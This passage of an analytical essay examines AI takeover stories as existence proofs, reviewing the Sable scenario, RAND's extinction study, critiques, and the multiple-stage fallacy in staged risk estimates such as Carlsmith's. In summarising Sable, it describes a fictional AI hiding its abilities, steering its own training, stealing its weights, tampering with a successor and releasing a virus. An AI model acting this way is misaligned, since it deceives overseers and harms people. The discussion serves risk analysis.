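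Gatlen also doubted the later 2029 deal, in which Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart agree to build a joint successor. The weaker AI would struggle to check that the stronger one was not cheating, and nobody may know how to combine two AIs' values. Humans have already lost control by this point in the story, but the deal could still matter to them, because without it the loss might not be permanent. In a hypothetical case that Gatlen used, open conflict between the two AIs had a 50% chance of destroying both. Any humans who survived might then regain control.

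### A path in doubtful steps

In one online forum exchange, a critic rewrote another participant's proposed path to catastrophe as a series of logical steps and questioned each one. The path starts from the observation that powerful organisations consist of people and so have to keep people well. AI weakens this need. Military and other rivals then gain by having computers search for ever more effective actions, and as computers control more of the physical world, the searches find increasingly destructive ones. The critic remarked that ten such steps, each 75% likely to be true, would have only about a 5% chance of all being true. The critic seems to have recognised that this figure covers only one path, and said that ideally one would average over all possible paths.

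Some of the objections concern steps that could be replaced without changing the outcome. The critic saw no reason to expect developers to adopt utility maximisers, AIs that push a single measure of success as high as they can. The defender replied that any AI able to withstand determined adversaries would pose similar dangers, whatever its design. The critic also denied that powerful organisations need people to thrive, citing the long history of slavery and genocide. That may refute the first step as stated, but it is no reason to expect a better outcome. If states could already prosper while destroying large numbers of people, then people had less protection for AI to remove.

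The critic suggested that people could check an AI's plans before carrying them out, or build AIs that accept correction. If every developer did this successfully, no AI could avoid correction, a step this story shares with others. The defender answered that a country that waited for human checks would lose to an enemy that did not. The stories about Agent-4 and Sable also depend on whether competition would weaken such checks, so settling that question would change the estimate for many stories at once.

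The critic also argued that intelligence may be able to predict only so far ahead, and that the speed of physical experiments may limit science. This would limit what any AI could achieve by thinking alone. The objection is strongest against routes where an AI invents decisive weapons in a few weeks, and weaker against a route like that of Agent-5, which spends years gaining the trust of governments and building factories before it turns on anyone.

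## Takeover stories as existence proofs

Testing a story step by step makes most sense if its writer meant it as a prediction. Many people who write about AI takeover say they had a smaller aim. They wanted to answer the question of how a computer program could possibly defeat all of humanity, so they described one way it might. Such a story is an *existence proof*, meant to show that at least one workable route exists. Its writer does not claim that events will follow that route.

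The term "existence proof" comes from mathematics, where one example is enough to show that something exists. The number 2 shows that an even prime exists, but it is the only one, so finding it is no reason to expect others. Similarly, one workable route to catastrophe would show that catastrophe can happen, but not whether it happens in most futures or in almost none. A takeover story is also weaker than a mathematical example, because nobody can check that a fictional AI's plan would work in the way they can check that 2 is even and prime.

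### Four meanings of "it could happen"

A reader who finishes a takeover story and concludes that "it could happen" might mean any of four things, which need very different evidence.

The weakest claim a takeover story can support is that the takeover is *logically possible*, meaning that its description contains no contradiction. Any coherent story establishes this, even one in which the AI wins by sending messages back in time, so hardly anyone argues about logical possibility.

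A takeover is *physically feasible* if the laws of nature and the materials and energy on Earth would allow it. Evidence for this has to come from calculations, experiments or precedents. A story's plot can't provide it, because a writer can have a machine build a factory overnight whether or not any real machine could.

A takeover is *reachable from present conditions* if some series of events leads to it from today's technology, companies and governments. A physically feasible plan may not be reachable, because it may need a tool that nobody will ever build. The relevant evidence includes tests of what AI systems can do, trends in their abilities, and the record of how well people notice and fix problems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have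 to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That finding dates from early 2026, and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later involved one of these abilities. The takeover stories are about AIs that nobody has built yet, so what matters is whether developers are on course to build one with all these abilities.

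Finally, a takeover may be *probable*. Showing this requires a conditional probability for each step and some estimate of all the futures outside the story, including those in which people avoid disaster. A probable takeover must also be reachable, feasible and logically possible, but a takeover can be all three without being probable.

### The story of Sable

Part II of Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI called Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video retelling of the story, quotes many of the book's assumptions. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons mostly in neuralese, like the AIs in *AI 2027*. Galvanic has it think about a set of mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. Its thinking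 changes so much in that time that a safeguard against escape, which had worked on earlier models, no longer triggers.

Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, but doesn't because a proof would attract attention. It also arranges its thoughts so that Galvanic's next round of training will strengthen the tendencies it wants to keep. Later it steals its weights, tampers with the smaller model that Galvanic makes from it, and builds an obedient specialist in biomedicine. Then it releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, and people turn to AI for cures.

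The story is coherent, so it establishes logical possibility. It is physically feasible only if the plot's assumptions about biology and computing are true. Whether it could be reached from the present depends partly on Sable's unusual abilities, several of which did not exist when the book came out. AI in Context removed some of them from its retelling, where Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. The makers wanted to show that a risky scenario may need only more capable versions of existing technology, not a major design breakthrough. These changes bring the start of the story closer to the present, but the writers still decided that the plan would work.

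### Do many paths lead to the same place?

Yudkowsky and Soares predict the ending of Sable's story but not its path, since a few choices make any particular path unlikely. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the book's online resources, they describe such an ending as an "easy call", one that can be foreseen because almost every path leads to it.

A story cannot show what share of possible futures end in catastrophe. If there were 1,000 possible futures, a writer looking for a catastrophe to describe would find one whether 900 of them ended that way or only 20. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but that they lacked the time and space. But a writer could find ten catastrophes in either case. The number of disaster stories would be better evidence if nobody had chosen the endings in advance, for example if many people with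 different views wrote forward from the same starting point and someone counted how the stories ended.

The authors also suggest three other ways the story could begin. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces a much more capable kind of AI. In another, progress stalls for years before somebody finds the missing idea. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and people patch each problem as it comes up until, one ordinary day, the world's AIs become able to push humanity aside. These beginnings are very different, but all three end badly only if the AIs have aims that nobody quite intended and become strong enough to win.

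Harms, the MIRI researcher, makes this dependence clearer in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a defence of the book. Harms quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs instead of one, and that all such futures end the same way "if a story like this one is allowed to begin". Harms also explains that the "It" in the book's title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. With that definition, it is unsurprising that the paths converge. The dispute is about whether developers would build such a system or something safer.

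An outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. A chess fan can expect a grandmaster to beat a beginner without predicting a single move. But the fan's confidence comes from the results of many earlier games, not from imagining one game that the grandmaster wins. For AI, Yudkowsky and Soares make the supporting argument in Part I of the book, where they argue that training gives AIs goals nobody chose, that power would help with nearly any goal, and that humans would be in the way. They accept that the story depends on these arguments, which they write "are what ultimately carry the case".

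They also invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, such stories make AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. This is a better test than another disaster story, because a believable good ending would count against their argument. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do something similar with "survival stories". In one, AI becomes extremely powerful but people succeed in giving it human values. They object to this story on the grounds that AIs will form goals that conflict with human ones. In both cases, the reader has to decide how hard alignment is before judging which stories are realistic.

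### A lower bound and a worst nightmare

Yudkowsky had used a much shorter takeover story in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. In the story, an AI with internet access gets the first piece of a powerful technology made by companies and a person who doesn't know an AI is involved. Yudkowsky offered it as support for the general claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonable way of influencing the world would not have difficulty gaining overwhelming power.

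Yudkowsky called the example a "lower-bound model" of what a superintelligence could do. If a human can think of a plan that would work, a superintelligence could do at least as well, and would presumably find something better. The example can therefore be challenged by showing that the plan cannot work, but not by pointing out that a real AI would do something else. Yudkowsky chose nanotechnology, machinery built on the scale of molecules, because detailed analysis seemed to show that even a conservative version would be powerful enough. If that analysis is wrong, the example no longer sets a lower bound, though a superintelligence might still have other ways to win.

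The example therefore concerns physical feasibility, and it rests on a technical judgement that few readers can check. It assumes that the superintelligence exists and does not mind killing people. Elsewhere in the piece, as reproduced in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties would be impossible to solve with 100 years and unlimited retries. He claims that humanity is not on course to solve them in time and on the first critical try. That is a forecast about researchers and companies, which facts about nanotechnology could not establish.

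Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, focused more on how a takeover could develop from the present. Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) starts with AI much like that of its time and reaches a takeover within two years. Clymer said that the story was not a prediction, and did not expect progress to be so fast or AI so hard to control. It was a worst nightmare, chosen from the most devastating futures that Clymer found plausible, and written in the hope that foresight would keep it from happening. Clymer compared the job to a mechanic's last-minute checks on a spacecraft. A list of possible faults is useful to the mechanic even if most of them never occur, but its length is not a measure of how likely a crash is.

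### RAND's search for a route

Yudkowsky and Clymer were already worried when they wrote their stories, but researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, began as sceptics. Michael Vermeer, who led their 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One good counterexample would refute this, so the team looked for one. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so the collapse of society did not qualify. They asked whether an AI could succeed and did not assess whether it would try.

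They examined three routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion on each.

| Route | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some people would probably survive even if every warhead exploded | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemics | Isolated communities would escape infection unless the AI took further action | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, but cannot rule it out |
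| Deliberate global heating | The AI would have to hide the production of potent greenhouse gases on an enormous scale | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help bring it about |

Extinction is hard to cause because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to keep working after the people who maintained its power and computers had died. The team found this requirement on every route, along with three others: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, and the ability to persuade or deceive humans for long enough to succeed. Vermeer judged that an AI lacking any of the four would fail, but thought someone could plausibly create one with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

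This gives a reader more to check than the story of Sable does. The heating route appears physically feasible, and the RAND team called it "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but they did not show that an AI could bring it about from present conditions. Their doubts about nuclear war are also informative, but they apply only to nuclear war on its own, and the team acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a pandemic.

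The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objected that the team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these three fields. It also argued that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

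The point about control is good, since RAND set out to assess extinction and many people worry more about losing control. The Rotterdam figure is weaker evidence, because the German army had already invaded and could have bombed other cities. An AI might need comparable force before anyone surrendered to it. One commenter complained that the reply should have included a concrete example of what an AI could do. The commenter was asking for an existence proof, and saying in general terms that a superintelligence would think of something does not provide one.

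### What reviewers said about Sable

In fiction, a plan works because the writer says so, and an impossible step can look much like a possible one. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier suspected a problem of this kind in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. She argued that its story relies on a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely introduce this idea, let alone defend it. If progress is gradual, Collier thought, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

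Harms replied that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about an AI that cannot improve itself much until well after humanity has lost power, because they wanted to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion. Harms also denied that gradual progress provides extra chances. If a killer asteroid were approaching, engineers would have learned a lot from earlier space missions but might still get only one attempt to deflect it.

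Collier answered in a comment on Harms's essay that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world. AIs could surpass human experts in many ways and still be unable to do it alone, and much would depend on how people and other AIs responded. Harms seems right that Sable succeeds without a sudden leap to vast superintelligence. But Collier's answer implies that a takeover story could also contain an impossible or very unlikely step in how others respond to the AI. Whoever writes the story chooses the moves for both sides, and so can make a plan succeed by having its opponents respond badly. Kraus raises this kind of doubt about Sable's careless makers and unsuspecting investigators.

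Other reviewers accepted that a superintelligence could take over but thought that this proved little. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025) compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to a five-year-old's plan to trap a parent and eat ice cream, and recommends the book to anyone who doubts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. But the reviewer thought the book had not proved that developers cannot build a superintelligence that answers questions well without giving it long-term goals of its own. The story of Sable does not support this claim, because Sable has such goals from early on.

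In a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill described the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had emphasised a much stronger claim, that superintelligence built on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone. Shlegeris wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he expects better odds, partly because people will have many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence. MacAskill and Shlegeris can both accept that Sable's route exists, which is all that an existence proof establishes.

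Shlegeris made his complaint in reply to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had said that MIRI cared much more about whether governments should be ready to slow or halt AI development than about whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. That priority may be reasonable for deciding policy, since a risk well below 20% could justify drastic measures, but it does not defend the claim in the book's title. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains more bluntly that readers would expect the book, given its title, to be full of evidence, yet one of its three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the evidence and arguments are in Part I. But Kraus thought that the whole book left open how hard alignment is, what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, which is the question the story mainly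 addresses.

Some readers still need to be shown that an AI takeover is possible. Someone who put the risk at almost zero because they could not imagine how software could hurt them should raise that estimate if experts check a takeover story and find that it could happen. The more their confidence came from that failure of imagination, the more they should raise it.

Readers may also mistake the illustration for a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares tried to prevent this by giving Sable several options at many points and saying that the plot follows one of them arbitrarily. But they also wrote that vividly imagining one path to ruin makes the danger feel more real to some people, and vivid detail can make a path seem more likely than it is. They expect the real future to be full of strange events that would seem unbelievable in a story, much as social media and widespread obesity would have been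 hard to explain to someone in 1925. They left such events out and described the result as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". A reader who finds the story realistic is therefore responding partly to that omission.

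## The multiple-stage fallacy: how multiplying steps gives an answer that is too low

Showing that a takeover is probable, not just possible, requires estimating how likely each step is. The obvious method is to list the steps, give each a probability and multiply. This seems to correct for people's tendency to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen when the events make a good story, but it can also produce an answer that is far too low. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that he used to call this mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people commit it while trying to avoid the conjunction fallacy. He later renamed it the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example came from an American election.

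### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician behind FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style article based on Yudkowsky's post, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to pass: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances together gives about 1.6%.

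By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages, and betting markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75%. On Silver's figures it should have been at most 25%, because two stages remained. Trump went on to win the nomination.

One result cannot show that a 2% forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Arbital accepts that a low estimate in August may have been reasonable. The market price is evidence against a narrower claim, that if Trump survived the first four stages, he would have at most a 25% chance of surviving the last two. Raising that 25% to 75%, while leaving the first four stages at 50% each, triples the original estimate from 1.6% to 4.7%.

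Fortune (2016) reported that in early January Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance. Silver later published his own account of what went wrong. According to the rival forecaster Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Silver said that he had "acted like a pundit" and had not built a real statistical model, and that he should have started at 10% to 12%. Six stages at 70% each would have given about 12%. Putting all six at 50% when the right figure is 70% gives an answer more than seven times too low, even though no single estimate is wildly wrong.

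### Failing to condition on earlier stages

Yudkowsky mainly objected that forecasters don't estimate each stage as though all the earlier ones had happened. He suspected that when Silver estimated Trump's chances of collecting delegates the following spring, he pictured the Trump of August 2015 instead of one who had by then beaten expectations four times. Yudkowsky added that knowing the rule may not be enough, because people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

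Early success can raise the probability of later success in two ways. First, it may help cause the later success. *Did data journalism lose*, another article from Wang's site, says that by January Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to tilt the contest towards him. Second, early success may be a sign of a hidden condition that helps at every stage, such as a candidate being more popular than experts believe. A forecaster who overlooks this kind of condition, called a *common cause*, can be badly wrong.

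Consider an event that needs six steps. There is a 20% chance that the world is favourable, in which case each step succeeds with a probability of 95%. Otherwise each step succeeds with a probability of 40%. In either kind of world the steps are independent of one another. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of world this is should give any single step, taken alone, a probability of (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.8 × 0.4), or 51%. Multiplying that figure by itself gives the wrong answer for all six:

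Stand-alone estimates: 0.51⁶ = 1.8%

True probability: (0.2 × 0.95⁶) + (0.8 × 0.4⁶) = 15%

The true probability is more than eight times higher because each success is evidence that the world is favourable, which makes the next success more likely.

| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, given the earlier successes | Chance that this step succeeds | Chance of all steps so far | Answer from multiplying 51% |
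|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% | 31% | 26% |
| 3 | 59% | 72% | 22% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 82% | 18% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 89% | 89% | 16% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 95% | 92% | 15% | 1.8% |

After five successes, the sixth step has a probability of 92%. An estimate that high would seem reckless to a forecaster who started at 51% and has not seen the first five steps succeed. If this forecaster raises each estimate above 51% by only half as much as the table does, the final answer is about 6%, still less than half the correct figure.

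Nearly all of the 15% comes from the favourable world. If the chance of that world were 40% instead of 20%, the probability that all six steps happen would roughly double, to 30%. The forecaster would therefore do better to spend time on which kind of world this is than on any one step, but that question is easy to overlook when working from a list of steps.

Success at one step can also make the next step less likely. In a takeover story, an AI's first theft might lead its makers to watch it more closely, which would make later steps harder. Multiplying the stand-alone probabilities would then give an answer that is too high. Estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened avoids errors in both directions.

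### Treating an optional stage as compulsory

Yudkowsky also complained that forecasters overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so the event may not need every stage they list. In his original post, he thought this had not played a critical role in Silver's forecast. The Arbital version does use the forecast as an example, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the endgame, a fight at the party convention, never took place. The two versions may differ just because of when they were written. A convention fight was still possible when Yudkowsky wrote his post, whereas the Arbital article mentions people's surprise at Trump's nomination.

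The answer also depends partly on how the stages are described. If a candidate with enough delegates is almost sure to be nominated, the last stage has a conditional probability close to 100%, and giving it 50% fails to condition on the earlier stages. But a convention fight also gives a second chance to a candidate who falls short. Someone with a 50% chance of winning enough delegates outright, and a 50% chance of winning the fight otherwise, has a 75% chance of the nomination (50% plus half of the remaining 50%). Treating the same two events as compulsory stages gives 25%. The match with the market price is a coincidence, but the example shows that two reasonable estimates can give very different answers depending on whether an event is a requirement or a fallback.

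Some people who make staged estimates about AI know of these dangers. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) ask "Is our framework a trick?" and warn against overlooking parallel paths and using unconditional probabilities where conditional ones are needed.

### Middling numbers and long lists

Yudkowsky's remaining charge concerns the numbers people feel comfortable giving. They tend to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone who divides an event into enough stages can make it look as unlikely as they please. If an event has a 90% chance and someone divides it into 20 equally likely stages, each must have a conditional probability of about 99.5%. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 95% will conclude that the event has only a 36% chance. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), his staged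 estimate of AI catastrophe, where he writes that additional premises will generally lower the final figure if people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. (Adding up middling estimates for many alternative routes has the opposite effect.)

Yudkowsky thought people who had read about overconfidence were especially prone to the multiple-stage fallacy. For the market price to be right, Trump needed something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Without the market, anyone who gave those figures would have been told that things people call 90% likely happen less than 90% of the time.

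One commenter on the post called the idea "dumb" and worried much more about people who are overconfident because of flimsy models. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky was describing a kind of overconfidence. A forecaster who moves the probability of every stage towards 50% is too cautious about each one, but ends up with a final answer such as 2%, which is a very confident claim that the event won't happen.

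A motivated sceptic has a reason to keep adding stages. One way to catch this is to multiply the estimates for a stage's parts and compare the result with the estimate for the whole stage. A forecaster might give a stage an 80% chance, then divide it into two parts and give each part 80%. The stage's chance has then dropped to 64%, although the forecaster has no new evidence about it. At least one of the estimates must be wrong. The 64% might still be the better figure, if dividing the stage made the forecaster notice a real obstacle.

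### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, rather than Silver's forecast. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that would have to go right and multiplied their probabilities. He defended himself in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

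Kaufman pointed out that his estimates were conditional, as a footnote to the original post had explained. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had also thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap and powerful computers. He saw no other routes worth counting. Doctors might revive the frozen body instead of scanning the brain, but he gave this less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are so toxic. He also had no motive to make the estimate low, since he had wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

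He accepted some of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having already been surprised several times, and took this as a reason to trust staged predictions less.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed why this could matter. By Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that he would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that did happen, one simple explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would probably also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. The success of cryonics would be a common cause, like the favourable world in the example above. Kaufman would have had to consider such possibilities for each of about 30 events.

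Kaufman thought the method was a good one in general, and his best evidence was the *conversion funnel*. A business that wants to predict how many people will buy something estimates what share will get through each step, then multiplies the shares. Kaufman said this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can count how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next, so its estimates are already conditional on the earlier steps, and it can check them against thousands of customers. Nobody can do that for a nomination race that happens once, let alone for an AI takeover.

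Still, the funnels work because of the chain rule, which applies everywhere. Multiplying the correct conditional probabilities gives the probability that all the stages are completed, however many there are. This is also the probability of the outcome if the outcome requires every stage and always happens when all of them are complete. So if the answer is too low, either some of the probabilities are too low or some of the stages are not necessary.

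For this reason several commenters disliked the word "fallacy". It lets a critic dismiss an estimate just because it has stages, without saying which number is wrong, and they thought Yudkowsky had done this to Kaufman. Besides naming some common errors, Yudkowsky said he had never used this style of reasoning and recommended that nobody else use it. To justify that recommendation, he would need to show that people usually get the inputs wrong even when they know about the errors and try to avoid them.

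### Is correlation the main problem?

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong essay by a user called AronT, argues that staged estimates come out systematically low and tries to explain why. AronT gives a 75% chance that the essay's claims are largely correct. Its main explanation is that people underestimate how strongly the stages are correlated. Other critics tend to blame missed routes to the outcome, but AronT thinks these usually matter little, because the outcome would seldom happen without the listed stages.

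Part of the reason, according to AronT, is that people often make these estimates because someone else disagrees with them. If the stages keep turning out as the other person expected, this supports that person's whole view of the subject, including parts the forecaster has never understood. AronT compares this to trading. Someone who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer, and loses each time, should hesitate before betting against it on Boeing, even if the reasons for the four bets are unrelated, because the trader has learned that the market tends to be right. In the same way, a forecaster who imagines three surprising stages happening should put more trust in whoever would have predicted them, which is difficult if the forecaster can't reconstruct that person's view.

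AronT also cites a mathematical result about idealised reasoners. After a simple process has produced enough true statements, such a reasoner comes to expect the next one to be true. But the result describes the long run, and a six-stage forecast may end well before then.

The essay's evidence is weak. AronT compared the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to its stages and found mostly positive correlations, meaning that a reviewer who thought one stage likely tended to think others likely too. AronT warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. Even a solid correlation would not show that any reviewer had failed to condition each stage on the earlier ones, because a mix of optimists and pessimists would produce the same pattern even if they all conditioned perfectly.

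The pattern matters to a reader who can't decide which reviewer to believe. If one reviewer gives each of five stages a 90% chance and another gives each 30%, a reader who averages them stage by stage gets 60% for each and 8% for all five. But this ignores the possibility that one reviewer is right about all five stages. The first reviewer's answer is 59% and the second's is 0.2%, so a reader who trusts them equally should say about 30%.

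AronT had seen several people claim that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low in practice, but no good evidence for it. Yudkowsky's post relies on two cases, one election and a forecast about reviving the dead that nobody can check yet.

### Does breaking a forecast into stages help?

Many good forecasters break questions into parts. Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* says that superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, start this way on hard questions, and it advises readers to do the same. A commenter quoted under Yudkowsky's post, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, remembered the top forecasters using staged estimates "all the time". This is some evidence that the method isn't doomed, though the top forecasters might do just as well without it.

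The most direct test is Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, in which 36 people forecast real events. The researchers combined people's probability estimates for separate events, some of them conditional, into forecasts of compound events, then compared these with the same people's direct forecasts of the compound events. The combined forecasts were no better calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities were no closer to how often the events happened. They were also no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. The study therefore doesn't support Kaufman's view that the method helps, but it also doesn't show the systematic underestimation that Yudkowsky and AronT expect.

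*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) is more encouraging. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, and their answers were more accurate and more consistent when the researchers calculated them from conditional probabilities. The students estimated how likely an answer was with and without a related event, and the researchers averaged the two estimates according to how likely the event was, as in the earlier example of an AI running its company's network. This is different from estimating a series of stages. An average always lies between the figures that go into it, and the study attributes the improvement partly to people's answers becoming less extreme. Multiplying stages pushes the answer towards zero, so it may well make answers more extreme.

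There is better evidence on how multiplying affects estimates of quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by estimating several parts and multiplying them. People who directly guessed the yearly number of car accidents in the United States were typically off by a factor of 93, while those who multiplied parts were typically off by a factor of less than 2. But for the yearly number of immigrants from Argentina, multiplying increased the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. Overall, multiplying helped with numbers in the millions or more, which people have little feeling for, and often made estimates of smaller numbers worse.

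MacGregor and Armstrong warned that multiplying is dangerous when the errors all go in the same direction. Two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. By the same arithmetic, six stages that are each 20% too low give a product that is 74% too low. Tiny probabilities might be another kind of number that people have no intuition for, and multiplying could then help with them, but none of the ten quantities was the probability of an event.

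Dividing a question into parts can at least expose a conflict between a person's own estimates. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2019 study that asked 96 people whether certain public figures would do something within 30 days, such as whether Theresa May would call an election or Rafael Nadal would play in a hard-court competition. Participants also estimated the action's chance of success and how high that chance would have to be before the person would act. Nearly 64% gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with these answers, for example by calling an action unlikely while rating its chance of success high enough for the person to try it. When participants forecast again afterwards, they resolved few of the conflicts. Such a conflict suggests a mistake, but it doesn't show whether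 the mistake is in the direct forecast or in the estimates of the parts.

Smaller questions have helped AI forecasters. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 500 questions about events in late 2025. For each question, other AI agents first researched and forecast three to five subquestions. This improved the model's average Brier score (the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better) from 0.141 to 0.132. But the model used the answers to the subquestions as background information and did not have to multiply them. It also had more research available. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* thought the same problem affects experiments with people, because asking someone to divide up a question makes them think about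 it for longer.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, another version of that essay, quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research. The reviewers found that few studies had compared decomposition with a control group, and that many proposals rested on "an act of faith". The essay suggests a simple experiment in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on every question, to control for extra effort. They would split a random selection of the questions into stages and answer the rest directly, and could finish 70 forecasts in under six hours. A test this small would detect only a large effect. Even with 500 questions, Bosse and colleagues found that the improvement disappeared in about one of every 18 resamples of their data.

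## Staged estimates of AI catastrophe and the disputes over them

Joseph Carlsmith's April 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contains the best-known staged estimate of AI catastrophe. It multiplied six probabilities and put the risk by 2070 at about 5%. Nate Soares used the same six premises and got 69%. Multiplying may have biased Carlsmith's estimate downward, his premises may leave out routes to catastrophe, or he and Soares may simply disagree about AI. Several other estimates have prompted similar disputes, and the right explanation is not always the same.

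### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These AIs also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
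|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
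| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit the premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises.

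He put little trust in the exact number. Optimistic inputs gave an answer of about 1% and pessimistic ones about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that he discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it.

Premise 2 is narrower than the claim that someone will try to build AI agents, since companies might do most of their work with AIs that lack one of the three APS properties. Some later critics found Carlsmith's 80% for this premise absurdly low, as though he had doubted that anyone would try to build agents at all. Raising it to 100% makes little difference, bringing the total to 6.4%. Someone who now regards both of the first two premises as settled would get 9.9% from the other four.

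### Did the number of stages decide the answer?

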